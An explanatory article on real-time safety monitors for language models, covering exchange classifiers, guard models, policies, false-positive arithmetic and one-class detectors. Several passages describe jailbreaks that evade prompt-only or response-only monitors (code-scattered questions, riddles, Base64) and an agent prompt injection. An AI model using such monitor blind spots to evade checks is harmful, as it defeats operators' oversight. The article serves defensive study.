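# Monitoring language model responses in real time: norms, detectors and alert thresholds

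## What a response monitor does and how its errors are counted

A response monitor scores a language model's responses as the model produces them and raises an alert when one departs too far from a norm, which is a written statement or a sample of acceptable responses. Companies that run chatbots and AI agents use monitors mainly to catch signs that someone has manipulated the model. Training teaches models to refuse dangerous requests but sometimes fails, so a monitor adds a second layer of protection that does not depend on the model refusing.

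A language model writes in tokens, pieces of text about the length of a short word. It uses all the text so far to compute a probability for each token in its vocabulary. The software around it picks one, adds it to the end and runs the model again, so a 600-token answer takes 600 rounds. A detector can therefore start checking an answer before it is finished. The same process makes manipulation possible. The operator's rules, the user's question and any web page the model has opened all reach it as one sequence of tokens, and any part of that sequence can affect what comes next. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) points out in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025) that a language model has no internal distinction between data and instructions.

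Attackers exploit this in two main ways, jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce output its safeguards are meant to prevent. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors against twelve families of jailbreak, including translation into Zulu, persuasive rewording, and strings of odd characters added to the end of a request. In a prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in material the model will read, such as an email, and the victim is usually the user. For example, an agent, a model that acts through tools such as a mail client or a payment service, may read a line telling it to forward the last ten invoices to a stranger, and then forward them.

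### Reading the prompt, the response or both

Checking the prompt takes little compute and happens before the model answers, but the attacker chooses how the prompt looks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a jailbreak that splits a harmful question into fragments and scatters them through a program as the return values of small functions. The prompt asks the model to analyse the code, join the fragments and answer the resulting question. To a classifier that reads only prompts, this looks much like ordinary programming work. Once the model starts to answer, it often writes out the reassembled question, which makes the attack detectable.

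A monitor that reads only the response can also miss harmful content. In another of their examples, the attacker poses a riddle whose solution is a method for making hydrochloric acid, with "sun's fire" and "sea's gift" standing in for the ingredients. The answer seems whimsical on its own, and its meaning is clear only when read with the riddle.

Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, therefore built an exchange classifier, which scores the response together with its prompt. Testers looking for jailbreaks found 13 serious ones in 695,000 queries against the older system, which had separate classifiers for prompts and responses. They found 2 in 226,000 queries against the exchange classifier, a little under half the earlier rate. The size of the gain is uncertain because two is a small count and the systems guarded different Claude models. The exchange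 classifier cost about 50% more to run.

How much checking the response adds depends on which attacks get past the prompt check. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) presents a defence that checks both input and output. On ChatGLM3-6B, a small open model, the input stage caught 93.1% of jailbreaks and the two stages together caught 93.9%, so the output stage caught only about one in nine of the jailbreaks that the input stage missed. That test used a fixed set of jailbreak methods. Checking the response adds more against the scattered-code attack, which came from people trying to get past a prompt classifier.

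The survey *SoK* (2025) lists inner-state detection as a third group of methods, alongside input-level and output-level detection. One example is a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes to produce each token) instead of its text.

### One response on its way through the monitor

The scattered-code jailbreak described earlier can serve as an example, with invented scores. The norm is a rule that responses must not help anyone make chemical weapons. The detector is an exchange classifier trained on examples that follow the rule and examples that break it. Every 20 tokens, it gives the exchange so far a score between 0 and 1, where higher means more suspicious. After 20 tokens, the model has written only that it will look at the code, and the score is 0.04. After 60 tokens, the model has put the first fragments next to each other,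 and the score is 0.45. After 80 tokens, the score is 0.91. This is above the operator's threshold of 0.80, so the monitor raises an alert. The alert triggers an action, which here is to stop the response and show the user a refusal. Other systems pass the case to a detector that uses more compute or to a human reviewer, or let a less capable model answer.

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) states the same rule formally: the alarm goes off at the first step where the score crosses the threshold, although in that paper low scores mean unsafe. Because one crossing is enough, each check adds another chance of a false alarm. A 600-token response scored every 20 tokens is checked 30 times. If each check had a 0.01% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, about 0.3% of acceptable responses would trigger one. Error rates for a response monitor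 should therefore be calculated per response, counting a response as flagged if any check raises an alert.

The monitor detects a departure from the norm, and any conclusion that an attacker caused it is an inference that can be wrong. Schirmer and colleagues applied their rule to wrong answers in mathematics as well as to harmful replies, and nobody had manipulated the model that gave the wrong answers. Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback* warns that harmless work in cybersecurity, biology and machine learning can trigger the company's classifiers, and OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* has a similar warning about legitimate security research. Even when there is an attacker, it may not be the user. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that content the user never typed can cause a block, because the company's checks also cover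 files, search results and connected services.

An alert is also different from a refusal by the model itself. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists cases where a classifier cuts off the stream separately from cases where the model declines in ordinary text. Only the classifier's interruptions are alerts, and a refusal count that includes both reflects the model's training as well as the monitor.

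### The four outcomes

Each response is either acceptable or unacceptable under the norm, and the monitor either raises an alert or does not, which gives four possible outcomes. The counts below are for 1,000,000 responses, of which 100 are harmful, and a monitor that catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest.

| | Harmful responses (100) | Acceptable responses (999,900) |
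|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | 90 correct alerts | about 1,000 false alarms |
| **No alert** | 10 misses | about 998,900 correctly left alone |

The detection rate is the share of harmful responses that raise an alert, here 90 out of 100. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable responses that raise an alert, here 0.1%. Both come from reading down the columns. Precision comes from reading across the top row and is the share of alerts that are correct, here 90 out of about 1,090, or 8%. The base rate is the share of all traffic that is harmful, here 0.01%.

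Sorting responses into the columns requires a norm, and the norm may not match what a user would call a mistake. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defines a false positive as a classifier firing on content outside its scope. That classifier's scope includes dual-use biology, such as virology that can serve medicine or weapons, so an alert on an honest virologist's question about such work is correct by this definition. The same page describes a safety margin, a band of very probably harmless requests that Anthropic blocks on purpose, and alerts on these requests still count as false positives.

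Precision follows from the other three quantities. With *b* for the base rate, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false positive rate:

precision = (*b* × *d*) / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

Below, the detection rate stays at 90% and only the false positive rate changes.

| False positive rate | False alarms | Correct alerts | All alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 500 | 90 | 590 | 15% |
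| 0.1% | 1,000 | 90 | 1,090 | 8% |
| 5% | 49,995 | 90 | 50,085 | 0.2% |

At a false positive rate of 5%, a reviewer would open more than 550 alerts for each real case. For even half the alerts to be correct, the rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one acceptable response flagged in every 11,000.

When harm is rare, precision depends almost entirely on how the false positive rate compares with the base rate. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) works through a case where the base rate (0.1%) and the false positive rate (1%) are both ten times those in the million-response example, and gets the same precision of 8.3%. When harm is frequent, a detector with a fairly high false positive rate is still useful. *StepShield* (2026) tested a language model as a judge of misbehaving agents on data in which 8.1% of cases were bad. The judge caught 95.4% of the bad cases with a 5.6%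 false positive rate, and about 60% of its alerts were right. With nearly the same false positive rate, only 0.2% of alerts in the million-response example would be right.

A realistic base rate is hard to determine. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) puts malicious queries at roughly 8% of real-world use, 800 times the figure in the example. But it counts what users ask, which it describes as only a proxy for how often the model behaves badly. Models refuse many malicious requests, and a monitor for one narrow danger, such as chemical weapons, targets only a small share of them. Precision is best reported for a range of base rates, as *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* recommends.

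Published tests seldom do this. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples in the mixed test sets. On a test set that is half attacks, the monitor in the last row of the table would have 95% precision. Many studies report AUROC instead, the probability that a random unacceptable response scores higher than a random acceptable one. AUROC does not change with the base rate, so it is convenient for comparing detectors but does not show how many alerts will be wrong. One detector that Abbasi and colleagues trained had an AUROC of 0.879 but raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one when 2% of sessions were under attack.

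### Flag rate, false positive rate and share of sessions

Companies rarely publish a false positive rate for live traffic, because measuring it requires knowing which responses were acceptable. They instead publish figures that are easier to count, such as the flag rate, which is the share of all traffic that ends in an alert, right or wrong. Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 during December 2025 and reported a flag rate of 0.05%, compared with 0.38% for an earlier version. The flag rate limits how high the false positive rate can be, because false alarms cannot outnumber alerts, but it does not determine precision, the share of alerts that are right. A flag rate of 0.05% means 500 alerts per million responses. If 100 of those million responses were harmful and the monitor caught 90, 18% of the alerts were right. If 400 were harmful and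 it caught 360, 72% of the alerts were right.

The system also has a low-compute first stage, which passed about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier. The second stage cleared nearly all of those exchanges, so 5.5% is neither the flag rate nor the false positive rate of the whole monitor.

Both rates depend on the traffic as well as the monitor. Cunningham and colleagues set their earlier exchange classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and it refused 0.038% of production traffic. Tehabsim and colleagues saw a shift in the other direction. For one detector on the model Llama-2, a threshold chosen to flag 5% of harmless prompts in a curated set flagged 23.6% of harmless prompts from real users.

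A third unit is the session. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it announced that the safeguards trigger, on average, in less than 5% of sessions. This figure counts every session with at least one alert, whether correct or false. It is therefore different from a 5% false positive rate per response, which would mean 50,000 false alarms per million responses, as in the bottom row of the table above. Suppose a monitor flags 0.05% of responses and its alerts fall at random. An alert would then occur in 1% of sessions of 20 responses and 4.9% of sessions of 100. Real alerts cluster, because someone who works on viruses all afternoon may set off a dozen in one session, and clustering lowers the share of sessions with an alert for a given flag rate. Converting between the two rates therefore requires knowing how long sessions are and how much alerts cluster.

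Other published figures are even less precise. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that an update had cut biology-related fallbacks, in which a less capable model answers instead, by about 85% in its testing. This is a relative change in alerts on one subject, and no rate can be calculated from it without a starting level. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says only that the company expects to reroute "a very small portion of traffic".

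### The two costs of delay

A detector needs some text before it can judge a response, and in the meantime the operator must either withhold that text or show it. A model that writes 50 tokens a second takes 12 seconds to write a 600-token answer. If the operator releases nothing until the monitor has scored the whole answer, every user waits that long, including the overwhelming majority whose responses are fine. Showing each token immediately avoids the wait, but if the alert comes at token 300, the user has already seen half the harmful answer.

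Schirmer and colleagues measure the lateness of alerts as detection delay, the average fraction of a response that the model has produced when a correct alert arrives. On mathematics problems, their simple threshold monitors flagged wrong solutions about halfway through. The average covers only the errors a monitor catches, so a monitor that finds the blatant early errors and misses the rest will look fast. In the same experiment, more elaborate monitors caught more of the wrong solutions, but caught them much later.

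In Anthropic's interface for developers, a classifier can stop a response before any text appears or partway through. Anthropic tells developers to discard partial output, which helps only if no one has read it yet. If the stop comes before any text and another model takes over, the user's wait for the first word includes the failed attempt. Agents raise a different problem because they can take actions that software cannot undo, such as sending a payment. Abbasi and colleagues score an agent's record only after the session has ended. This adds no waiting time, but it means their detection rate counts hijacked sessions found after the attacker's action is complete.

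## Write down what counts as an acceptable response

Nobody can count false alarms or misses until someone has decided which responses are acceptable. A norm is a record of that decision, such as a list of prohibited content, a description of the task or subject the model is meant to handle, or a sample of responses people have approved.

Suppose a furniture shop runs a chatbot. A customer whose sofa is late falsely tells it that a manager has approved a full refund. The chatbot replies: "I'm sorry about the delay. Your sofa will arrive on Thursday. I have refunded the full price to your card, and you can keep the sofa."

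This reply is acceptable under a list that bans weapons advice, malware and hate speech, because nothing in it is dangerous. Under a description of the task, the verdict depends on the wording. The reply is acceptable under "Answer questions about orders, deliveries and refunds", since it stays on the subject, but it is a clear violation if the description adds "offer at most £50 in compensation and pass larger claims to staff". Comparing the reply with a sample of past replies would probably not flag it, because good replies also contain apologies, delivery dates and refunds, and this one differs only in the amount. The comparison is more likely to cause a false alarm on a good but unusual reply, such as advice to ring a vet because the customer's dog has eaten some of the stuffing.

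Only the compensation rule catches the manipulation here, but task descriptions do not suit every system. A general-purpose assistant has no task that anyone could describe in full, so its operator has little choice but to list what it must not do. With a list, each alert can also be traced to a rule, and odd but harmless responses do not trigger alerts. But a list covers only the harms someone thought of in advance.

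A task description needs no catalogue of harms and suits narrow deployments. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) mentions a financial adviser that must give regulatory disclaimers and an educational platform that must filter content by age. But a task description causes a false alarm whenever a customer asks for something reasonable that its author did not foresee. With a sample of replies, the operator does not have to write rules, and the sample captures tone and format, which are hard to put into words. But an alert based on a sample comes with no reason, and any bad replies in the sample become part of the norm. The shop could combine forms, with a list for dangers and a task description for refunds.

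The norm must also specify whether it covers the user's intent, the content the model produces, or both. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) labels intent and content separately. A user who asks for a defamatory message and gets a refusal has shown bad intent, but the conversation contains no harmful content. A user who innocently asks for a summary of a forum thread may get harassing material back. A prompt injection can cause harmful output even when the user means no harm, so a monitor that checks only for bad intent in users would miss it.

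An operator who writes no norms relies on those the vendor trained into the model. *Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (2026) describes these built-in norms as typically vague and outside the deploying organisation's control.

### Why a short definition is not enough

Vendors typically define each prohibited category in a sentence or two, which leaves room for interpretation. Berlin and Swanda at Cisco measured how much by having GPT-5.4 label 392 conversations from HarmBench, a public test set for AI safety, under six definitions of each category. For hate speech, any two sets of labels differed on at most 20 conversations per 1,000. For non-violent crime, which ranges from copyright infringement to drug manufacture, the labels differed on 209 to 587 per 1,000. The model and the conversations stayed the same, so nearly all of this variation came from the definitions.

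Their remedy is a constitution, a long document of rules for one category. The harassment constitution is more than 300 lines long and contains required elements, decision logic, rulings on borderline cases and worked examples. To write it, they merged a public description, a workbook for human labellers and a prompt in the program code. These sources contradicted one another on points such as whether criticism of a public figure's work counts as harassment.

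GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed about harassing content in 47.2 of every 1,000 ordinary chatbot conversations from WildChat when they used a one-paragraph definition, but in only 1.5 when they used the longer constitution. Berlin and Swanda treat each remaining disagreement as a possible gap in the rules. An AI tool traces the disagreement to a section of the constitution and drafts an amendment, a person accepts or rejects it, and the models then label the same conversations again.

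### Turning the rules into training examples

Small, fast detectors learn from labelled examples, so someone has to turn the constitution into training data. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for this, developed at Anthropic before Cunningham and colleagues built their exchange classifier.

They begin by writing down what counts as harmful and what counts as harmless. For chemical weapons, the harmful list includes acquiring, purifying and scaling up production of restricted chemicals. The harmless list includes common medications, household chemicals and high-school chemistry. They consider the harmless list essential for limiting refusals of legitimate requests. If every chemistry example in the training data were harmful, a detector could score well in training by flagging all chemistry.

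Next, a language model without refusal training writes requests for every category and both harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any accidental refusals. The generating model writes each example to fit one side of the constitution, and that side determines the example's label. Software then multiplies the examples by translating them, rewording them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks, and a model invents further attacks. The developers add ordinary harmless text and fine-tune a language model on the whole collection, which means continuing its training on this one task.

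Borderline material is the hardest part to define. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an open classifier for prompts, built from a constitution with 46 policies and 2,940 subcategories. For each harmful subcategory, the developers generated harmless examples with the same topic and vocabulary but a different purpose. Their entry for arson lists words that appear in both harmful and harmless prompts, such as "accelerant" and "pour pattern", and gives fire investigation as the legitimate use most easily confused with it. A detector trained on both kinds of example cannot succeed by spotting the shared words. Of about 1.26 million training and test records, 35% are harmful, 48% are harmless but close to a boundary, and 17% are everyday requests.

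Synthetic prompts tend to be cleaner and more explicit than what people really type, so *HaloGuard 1.0* based its prompts on the style of real ones. A generator can also mislabel harmful requests as harmless when they are framed as fiction or history, so *HaloGuard 1.0* had to keep these out of its harmless examples.

Subject experts then review the rules. When Anthropic revised its biology classifier in August 2026, it rewrote the constitution to describe benign uses in detail and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. It then produced new training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught harmful and dual-use research content. Any later change to the rules requires repeating these steps.

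### Guard models that read the policy at run time

A guard model, a separate language model trained to classify prompts or responses, can avoid that cycle if it takes the policy as part of its input. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a traditional classifier is not given the policy and has to infer it from labelled examples, whereas gpt-oss-safeguard receives both the policy and the content and reasons about whether the content violates the policy. With such a model, the furniture shop could raise its compensation limit to £75 by editing one line of its policy.

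Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard have categories fixed in training. *DynaGuard* (2025) and *SingGuard* (2026) present models that accept a policy at run time. Qwen3Guard is harder to classify. *AdaGuard* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the run-time models, but an unrelated paper with the same short title, *AdaGuard: An Adaptive Guard Model with User-defined Policies* (2026), reports that the Qwen3Guard-Gen version keeps its fixed categories even when the prompt contains a policy. A model may therefore accept a policy as text without applying it.

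Kazemi Rad and colleagues at the bank Capital One compared both kinds on policies they had kept out of their own model's training. F1 combines precision and detection rate into a single score, with a maximum of 100.

| Guard model | Policy | F1 | Seconds per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | fixed | 73.7 | 0.83 |
| WildGuard (7B) | fixed | 77.5 | 1.44 |
| DynaGuard (8B), no written reasoning | run time | 79.6 | 2.34 |
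| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B), low effort | run time | 86.7 | 8.12 |
| AdaGuard, reasons only on hard cases | run time | 88.2 | 7.45 |

The fixed models do fairly well partly because the test policies came from public safety datasets, whose categories resemble the ones they learned. They would be much less suited to a rule about sofa refunds. The slower models cannot check an answer every 20 tokens if each check takes eight seconds and the whole answer takes twelve seconds to write. At high reasoning effort, gpt-oss-safeguard took 63 seconds and its F1 fell to 77.7.

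OpenAI recommends run-time policies when a harm is new or changing, labelled examples are scarce, or explanations matter more than speed. It reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still perform better. Internally, it uses small classifiers to select content for the reasoning model, but safety reasoning still used as much as 16% of total compute in some recent launches.

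Some guards also seem to rely more on general ideas of harm than on the rules they are given. Li and colleagues took unsafe examples, deleted only the rule that each one broke, and checked whether the verdict changed to safe, as it should. DynaGuard-8B changed its verdict in 36% of cases. Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, did so in 64%, or 82% when it reasoned first. Reordering the rules, which should make no difference, lowered DynaGuard's accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2%. An operator can run both tests on a candidate guard in an afternoon. *SingGuard* addresses the problem by training on examples in which the same content gets different labels under different rules.

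Rules that depend on one another are even harder to apply. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could identify which rules a conversation broke, using policies of about 20 rules each. GPT-5.5, the best model tested, named the exact set in 54.0% of cases when the rules were independent, 35.3% when some rules made exceptions to others or applied only under certain conditions, and 12.9% when the policy used invented concepts. Naming the exact set is a much stricter test than deciding whether to raise an alert, and few operators write policies in invented terms. But exceptions are common in customer service, for example "No refunds above £50, unless the item arrived damaged".

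OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) advises dividing a policy into instructions, definitions, criteria and borderline examples. It also advises avoiding words like "usually" and stating which rule takes precedence when two conflict. Based on early testing, it suggests 400 to 600 tokens as the best length. Berlin and Swanda's results suggest that longer policies can work too. The 20B version of gpt-oss-safeguard disagreed with Claude Opus 4.6 about harassing content in 29.3 conversations per 1,000 when given a paragraph, and in 1.9 per 1,000 when given their constitution of more than 300 lines. An operator should test both lengths on its own cases.

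### Dual-use requests and the safety margin

Some requests are hard to classify even with carefully written rules, because the same answer helps both attackers and defenders. Anthropic divides cybersecurity into four categories for the classifiers that guard Claude Fable 5.

| Category | Examples | Anthropic's reasoning | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, malware development, evading antivirus software | Attackers gain far more than defenders | Block |
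| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, escaping from a virtual machine | Security professionals do this daily, but it imitates an attack | Block until access controls improve |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Use leans towards defence | Allow many, block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, patching, log analysis, reverse engineering of malware | Little or no chance of abuse | Allow |

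In the high-risk category, whether a response is acceptable depends on whether the user is authorised, and the text may not show this. A tester with a contract and an intruder can type the same request and receive the same answer. A detector that sees only the text cannot tell them apart, however well it is trained, so the norm has to block both, allow both or rely on outside information such as verified identity.

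Finding software vulnerabilities falls into two of the categories. It is low-risk if other tools can find the flaws, and high-risk if other widely available models would struggle to find them. A labeller therefore needs to know what competing models can do, and the correct label for an exchange can change when a competitor releases a better model. Anthropic also leaves some subjects out of scope, including fraud without malware and cheating in games. If the cybersecurity classifier doesn't flag a scam email, that doesn't count as a miss under its norm.

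The choice of safety margin also affects where the line falls. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that, with the margin, a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. Harmful requests are then less likely to slip past. The margin also limits the damage from small jailbreaks, because an attacker who gets slightly past the classifier reaches only the probably harmless requests in the margin.

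This choice can greatly change how many requests are blocked, as an invented example shows. Suppose a detector correctly sorts 1,000 security requests into 10 prohibited, 90 high-risk, 300 low-risk and 600 benign. If the operator blocks only prohibited requests, it stops 10. Adding the high-risk category brings the total to 100, and adding half of the low-risk requests as a safety margin brings it to 250. Those last 150 blocks amount to a false positive rate of 17% among the 900 low-risk and benign requests. Because the detector made no errors, the operator can remove these blocks only by moving the line between acceptable and blocked requests. Anthropic moved its line for biology in August 2026.

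### How far labellers agree

Experts disagree about some cases even when the line is written down. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) asked three security experts to rate requests for a proof of concept, a demonstration that a software flaw is real. They rated how close a minimal correct answer would bring someone to a working attack, on a four-point scale with the line between safe and risky in the middle. Pairs of experts gave the same rating 52.5% of the time and put the request on the same side of the line 82.4% of the time.

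The ratings still tracked how much a proof of concept helped an attacker. When the researchers gave the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash a proof of concept from the highest level, it built working attacks in 26 of 27 tasks, compared with 15 without one. Proofs of concept from the lowest level led to no working attacks.

People also often disagree about borderline cases in other subjects. In *BabelSafe* (2026), people agreed with the dataset's labels on 88.1% of plain requests but only 72.6% of responses written to fall near a rule's boundary. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) collected prompts that a strong guard model had got wrong, and its labellers reached a kappa of 0.55, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

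Detailed rules do not stop human labellers from disagreeing. Three people who had Berlin and Swanda's full constitution for non-violent crime did not all agree on 301 of every 1,000 conversations. For three language models with the same document, the figure was 84. Some of the people had filed cases under a neighbouring category or reacted to alarming words without applying the exclusions. The models' remaining disagreements on WildChat were mostly ambiguous cases, where each model cited a different rule from the document and the answer depended on how suspicious one should be of the user. On the public dataset BeaverTails, *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that any two model labellers conflicted on 10% to 20% of samples. Agreement between models is also weaker evidence than it looks, since they may share the same mistake.

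A test measures agreement with its labels, so errors in the labels limit what it can show. Suppose each of the *CyberDualEval* experts errs independently and equally often, and every case has a right answer. Their 82.4% agreement then implies that each expert is wrong about 10% of the time. A perfect monitor would score only about 90% against one expert's labels and about 97% against the majority vote of three. Shared errors would lower the 97% figure and could also reward a monitor for making the same mistakes. In *HaloGuard 1.0*, the developers reviewed the harmful prompts their classifier had apparently missed and judged most to be labelling errors in the benchmarks.

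Low false positive rates are especially hard to confirm. If 1% of the test responses labelled acceptable are actually harmful, a perfect monitor will flag all of them and appear to have a false positive rate of 1%. That is ten times the 0.1% in the earlier example of a million responses. Ordinary traffic contains fewer borderline cases, which helps, but not enough. Under the detailed constitutions, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 still disagreed on 0.04% to 0.19% of WildChat conversations, depending on the category and on whether they were judging intent or content. This is about the size of the error rate the operator is trying to measure. To support a claim of 0.1%, the operator would need experts to re-examine each flagged response, and would have to report separately the cases on which the experts still disagree.

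## Measure how far a response lies from typical safe ones

An operator whose norm is a sample of acceptable texts can build a detector from that sample alone, without harmful examples. This approach, one-class detection, scores a new text by how much it differs from the sample. Researchers also call it out-of-distribution detection, because an alert suggests that the text comes from a different population than the sample.

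A one-class detector needs no examples of attacks, which is useful because attackers keep inventing new methods. A guard model learns from examples of harm and can miss attacks that look different from them. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, gave the guard model Llama Guard 100 harmful prompts in plain English, and it blocked 72% of them. When they encoded the same prompts in Base64, which turns text into strings of letters and digits, it blocked 12%. A one-class detector could flag the encoded prompts because a Base64 string looks nothing like an ordinary prompt. But the method works only if harmful texts are unusual and harmless ones are not.

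### From text to distance

The first step is to turn each text into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. An embedding model gives similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. A monitor can also use the activations of the monitored model or of a guard model, which are already vectors. The second step is to describe the region that the vectors of safe texts occupy, and the third is to score a new text by its distance from that region.

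One score is the average distance to the nearest safe examples. If *d*₁ to *d*ₖ are the straight-line distances from a new vector *z* to its *k* nearest safe vectors, then:

score(*z*) = (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₖ) / *k*

Mahalanobis distance instead summarises the safe vectors by their mean *μ* and their covariance matrix *Σ*, which records how much each coordinate varies and which coordinates vary together:

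score(*z*) = √[(*z* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*z* − *μ*)]

Multiplying by the inverse of *Σ* gives less weight to differences in directions where safe vectors vary more.

Suppose the furniture shop's replies had only two coordinates, the seriousness of the complaint and the size of the compensation offered. Five approved replies have the vectors (1, 2), (2, 1), (3, 3), (4, 5) and (5, 4), so more serious complaints tend to get larger offers. The mean is (3, 3), each coordinate has a variance of 2, and the covariance is 1.6. Two new replies arrive, both with large offers.

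| New reply | Vector | Straight-line distance from mean | Average distance to 2 nearest | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious complaint, large offer | (5, 5) | 2.83 | 1.00 | 1.49 |
| Trivial complaint, large offer | (1, 5) | 2.83 | 2.91 | 4.47 |

For the second reply, *z* − *μ* is (−2, 2), and the expression under the root is (2 × 4 + 2 × 4 + 2 × 1.6 × 4) / 1.44 = 20, which gives a Mahalanobis distance of about 4.47. For the first reply, the last term in the bracket is negative, so the expression is 2.22 and the distance is about 1.49. The approved replies have distances of at most 1.58, so a threshold of 2 would flag only the second reply. Straight-line distance cannot separate the two replies because both are equally far from the mean.

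Real embeddings have no separate coordinate for compensation. Each number mixes many properties of the text, and changing one amount may hardly move the vector, so a comparison with past replies would probably miss the shop's improper refund. Mahalanobis distance can also miss strange texts when the safe texts form separate groups, such as replies about refunds and replies about delivery times. The mean then lies between the groups, and a strange text that lands there gets a low score. Nearest-neighbour distance avoids this problem, but the monitor must store the whole sample and search it for every check.

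Yang and colleagues measure a prompt's Mahalanobis distance from the mean of safe prompts and from the mean of known unsafe prompts. They treat the prompt as unfamiliar when both distances exceed a threshold. This detected 95.5% of the jailbreak prompts in their test, with 96.8% precision. The method is not purely one-class, because its training data included harmful prompts and some jailbreaks.

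### Results on prompts

Plain distances do badly on general-purpose embeddings. *Trust the Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) tested both scores above on prompts. On the harmful prompts in BeaverTails, nearest-neighbour distance had an AUROC of 0.22 and Mahalanobis distance 0.25. Both are below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so the harmful prompts tended to look more typical than the safe ones.

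Their own method, T3, uses three embedding models and takes four measurements with each. It draws a ball around every safe vector, just large enough to reach that vector's nearest safe neighbours. Two of the measurements are whether the new prompt falls inside any of these balls and how many contain it. T3 then draws a ball around the new prompt, just large enough to reach its nearest neighbours among the other prompts under test. The other two measurements are whether any safe examples fall inside this ball and what share of them do. A statistical model fitted only to safe prompts turns the 12 numbers into one score.

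For most tests, Ganguly and colleagues fitted T3 to about 40,000 ordinary prompts from public collections of instructions. They compared it with guard models, commercial moderation services and older one-class methods on 18 benchmarks. On OffensEval, a collection of offensive social media posts, they report a false positive rate of 2.0% at a detection rate of 95%, compared with 75.2% for the guard model DuoGuard, which they call the best baseline. But the commercial Perspective API did better than DuoGuard, with 51.7%, and it beat T3 on Civil Comments, with a rate of 14.1% against T3's 17.2%. T3 was much weaker on requests for harmful help, where its better version had reported false positive rates of 15.8% on AdvBench, 58.5% on HarmBench and 78.5% on BeaverTails.

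These figures seem to be the share of harmful prompts that T3 misses when it flags 5% of safe ones, rather than false positive rates. One test used 46 harmful prompts and 250 safe ones, and its reported rate of 4.35% matches 2 out of 46 but no whole number out of 250. T3's rates on another benchmark, OR-Bench, also fit the 600 harmful prompts and not the 1,500 safe ones. If this reading is right, T3 caught 98% of the OffensEval posts and about 41% of the HarmBench prompts.

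T3 also depends on what else is in the test batch. In a batch with many harmful prompts, each has similar ones nearby, so its ball stays small and contains few safe examples. In live traffic, where harmful prompts are rare, most of a harmful prompt's neighbours would be harmless and its ball would probably grow to include safe examples. When Ganguly and colleagues removed the two measurements that use the batch, the reported error rate rose from at most 1.6% to between 21% and 35%. They also ran T3 on unfinished responses, but only to measure its speed, so their detection rates apply to prompts.

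### Results on activations and whole conversations

Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, score the monitored model's activations at the last token of its response. They first pass the activations through a sparse autoencoder, an extra network that converts a vector of about 4,000 numbers into one of about 16,000, of which only around 100 are nonzero. Each of the new numbers should represent one concept.

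Similar responses tend to involve the same few concepts, a pattern Chen and colleagues call local sparsity. They group the safe examples into 50 to 200 clusters and assign each new response to the cluster with the nearest centre. The response's score is its distance from that centre, counting only the concepts that occur most often in the safe sample. A second version learns which concepts to count in each cluster and scores a response by how badly a network adapted to that cluster reconstructs the original activations.

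They used about 206,000 safe examples for each of six models. The harmful test examples came from BeaverTails, the hate-speech dataset ToxiGen and eight kinds of attack on HarmBench. The baselines included a Gaussian mixture, which describes the safe region as several overlapping clouds, and a probe trained on harmful examples. The table gives detection rates at a 5% false positive rate for three of the models.

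| Detector | Llama 3 8B | GPT-oss 20B | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent concepts | 45.7% | 53.5% | 26.4% |
| Learned concepts | 45.0% | 71.9% | 64.2% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 40.9% | 42.1% | 64.1% |
| Gaussian mixture | 38.1% | 72.5% | 62.4% |
| Probe trained on harmful examples | 90.5% | 94.8% | 94.2% |

AUROC greatly understates the gap between the one-class detectors and the probe. On Llama 3 8B, the frequent-concepts detector had an AUROC of 0.937 and the probe had 0.972, but the probe caught twice as many harmful responses.

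The tests also only weakly support the idea that local sparsity is essential. Across the five larger models, the two new detectors had average AUROCs of 0.904 and 0.909, while the Gaussian mixture without an autoencoder had 0.903. A version that followed the idea more closely, by picking the most frequent concepts separately for each cluster, reached only 0.790.
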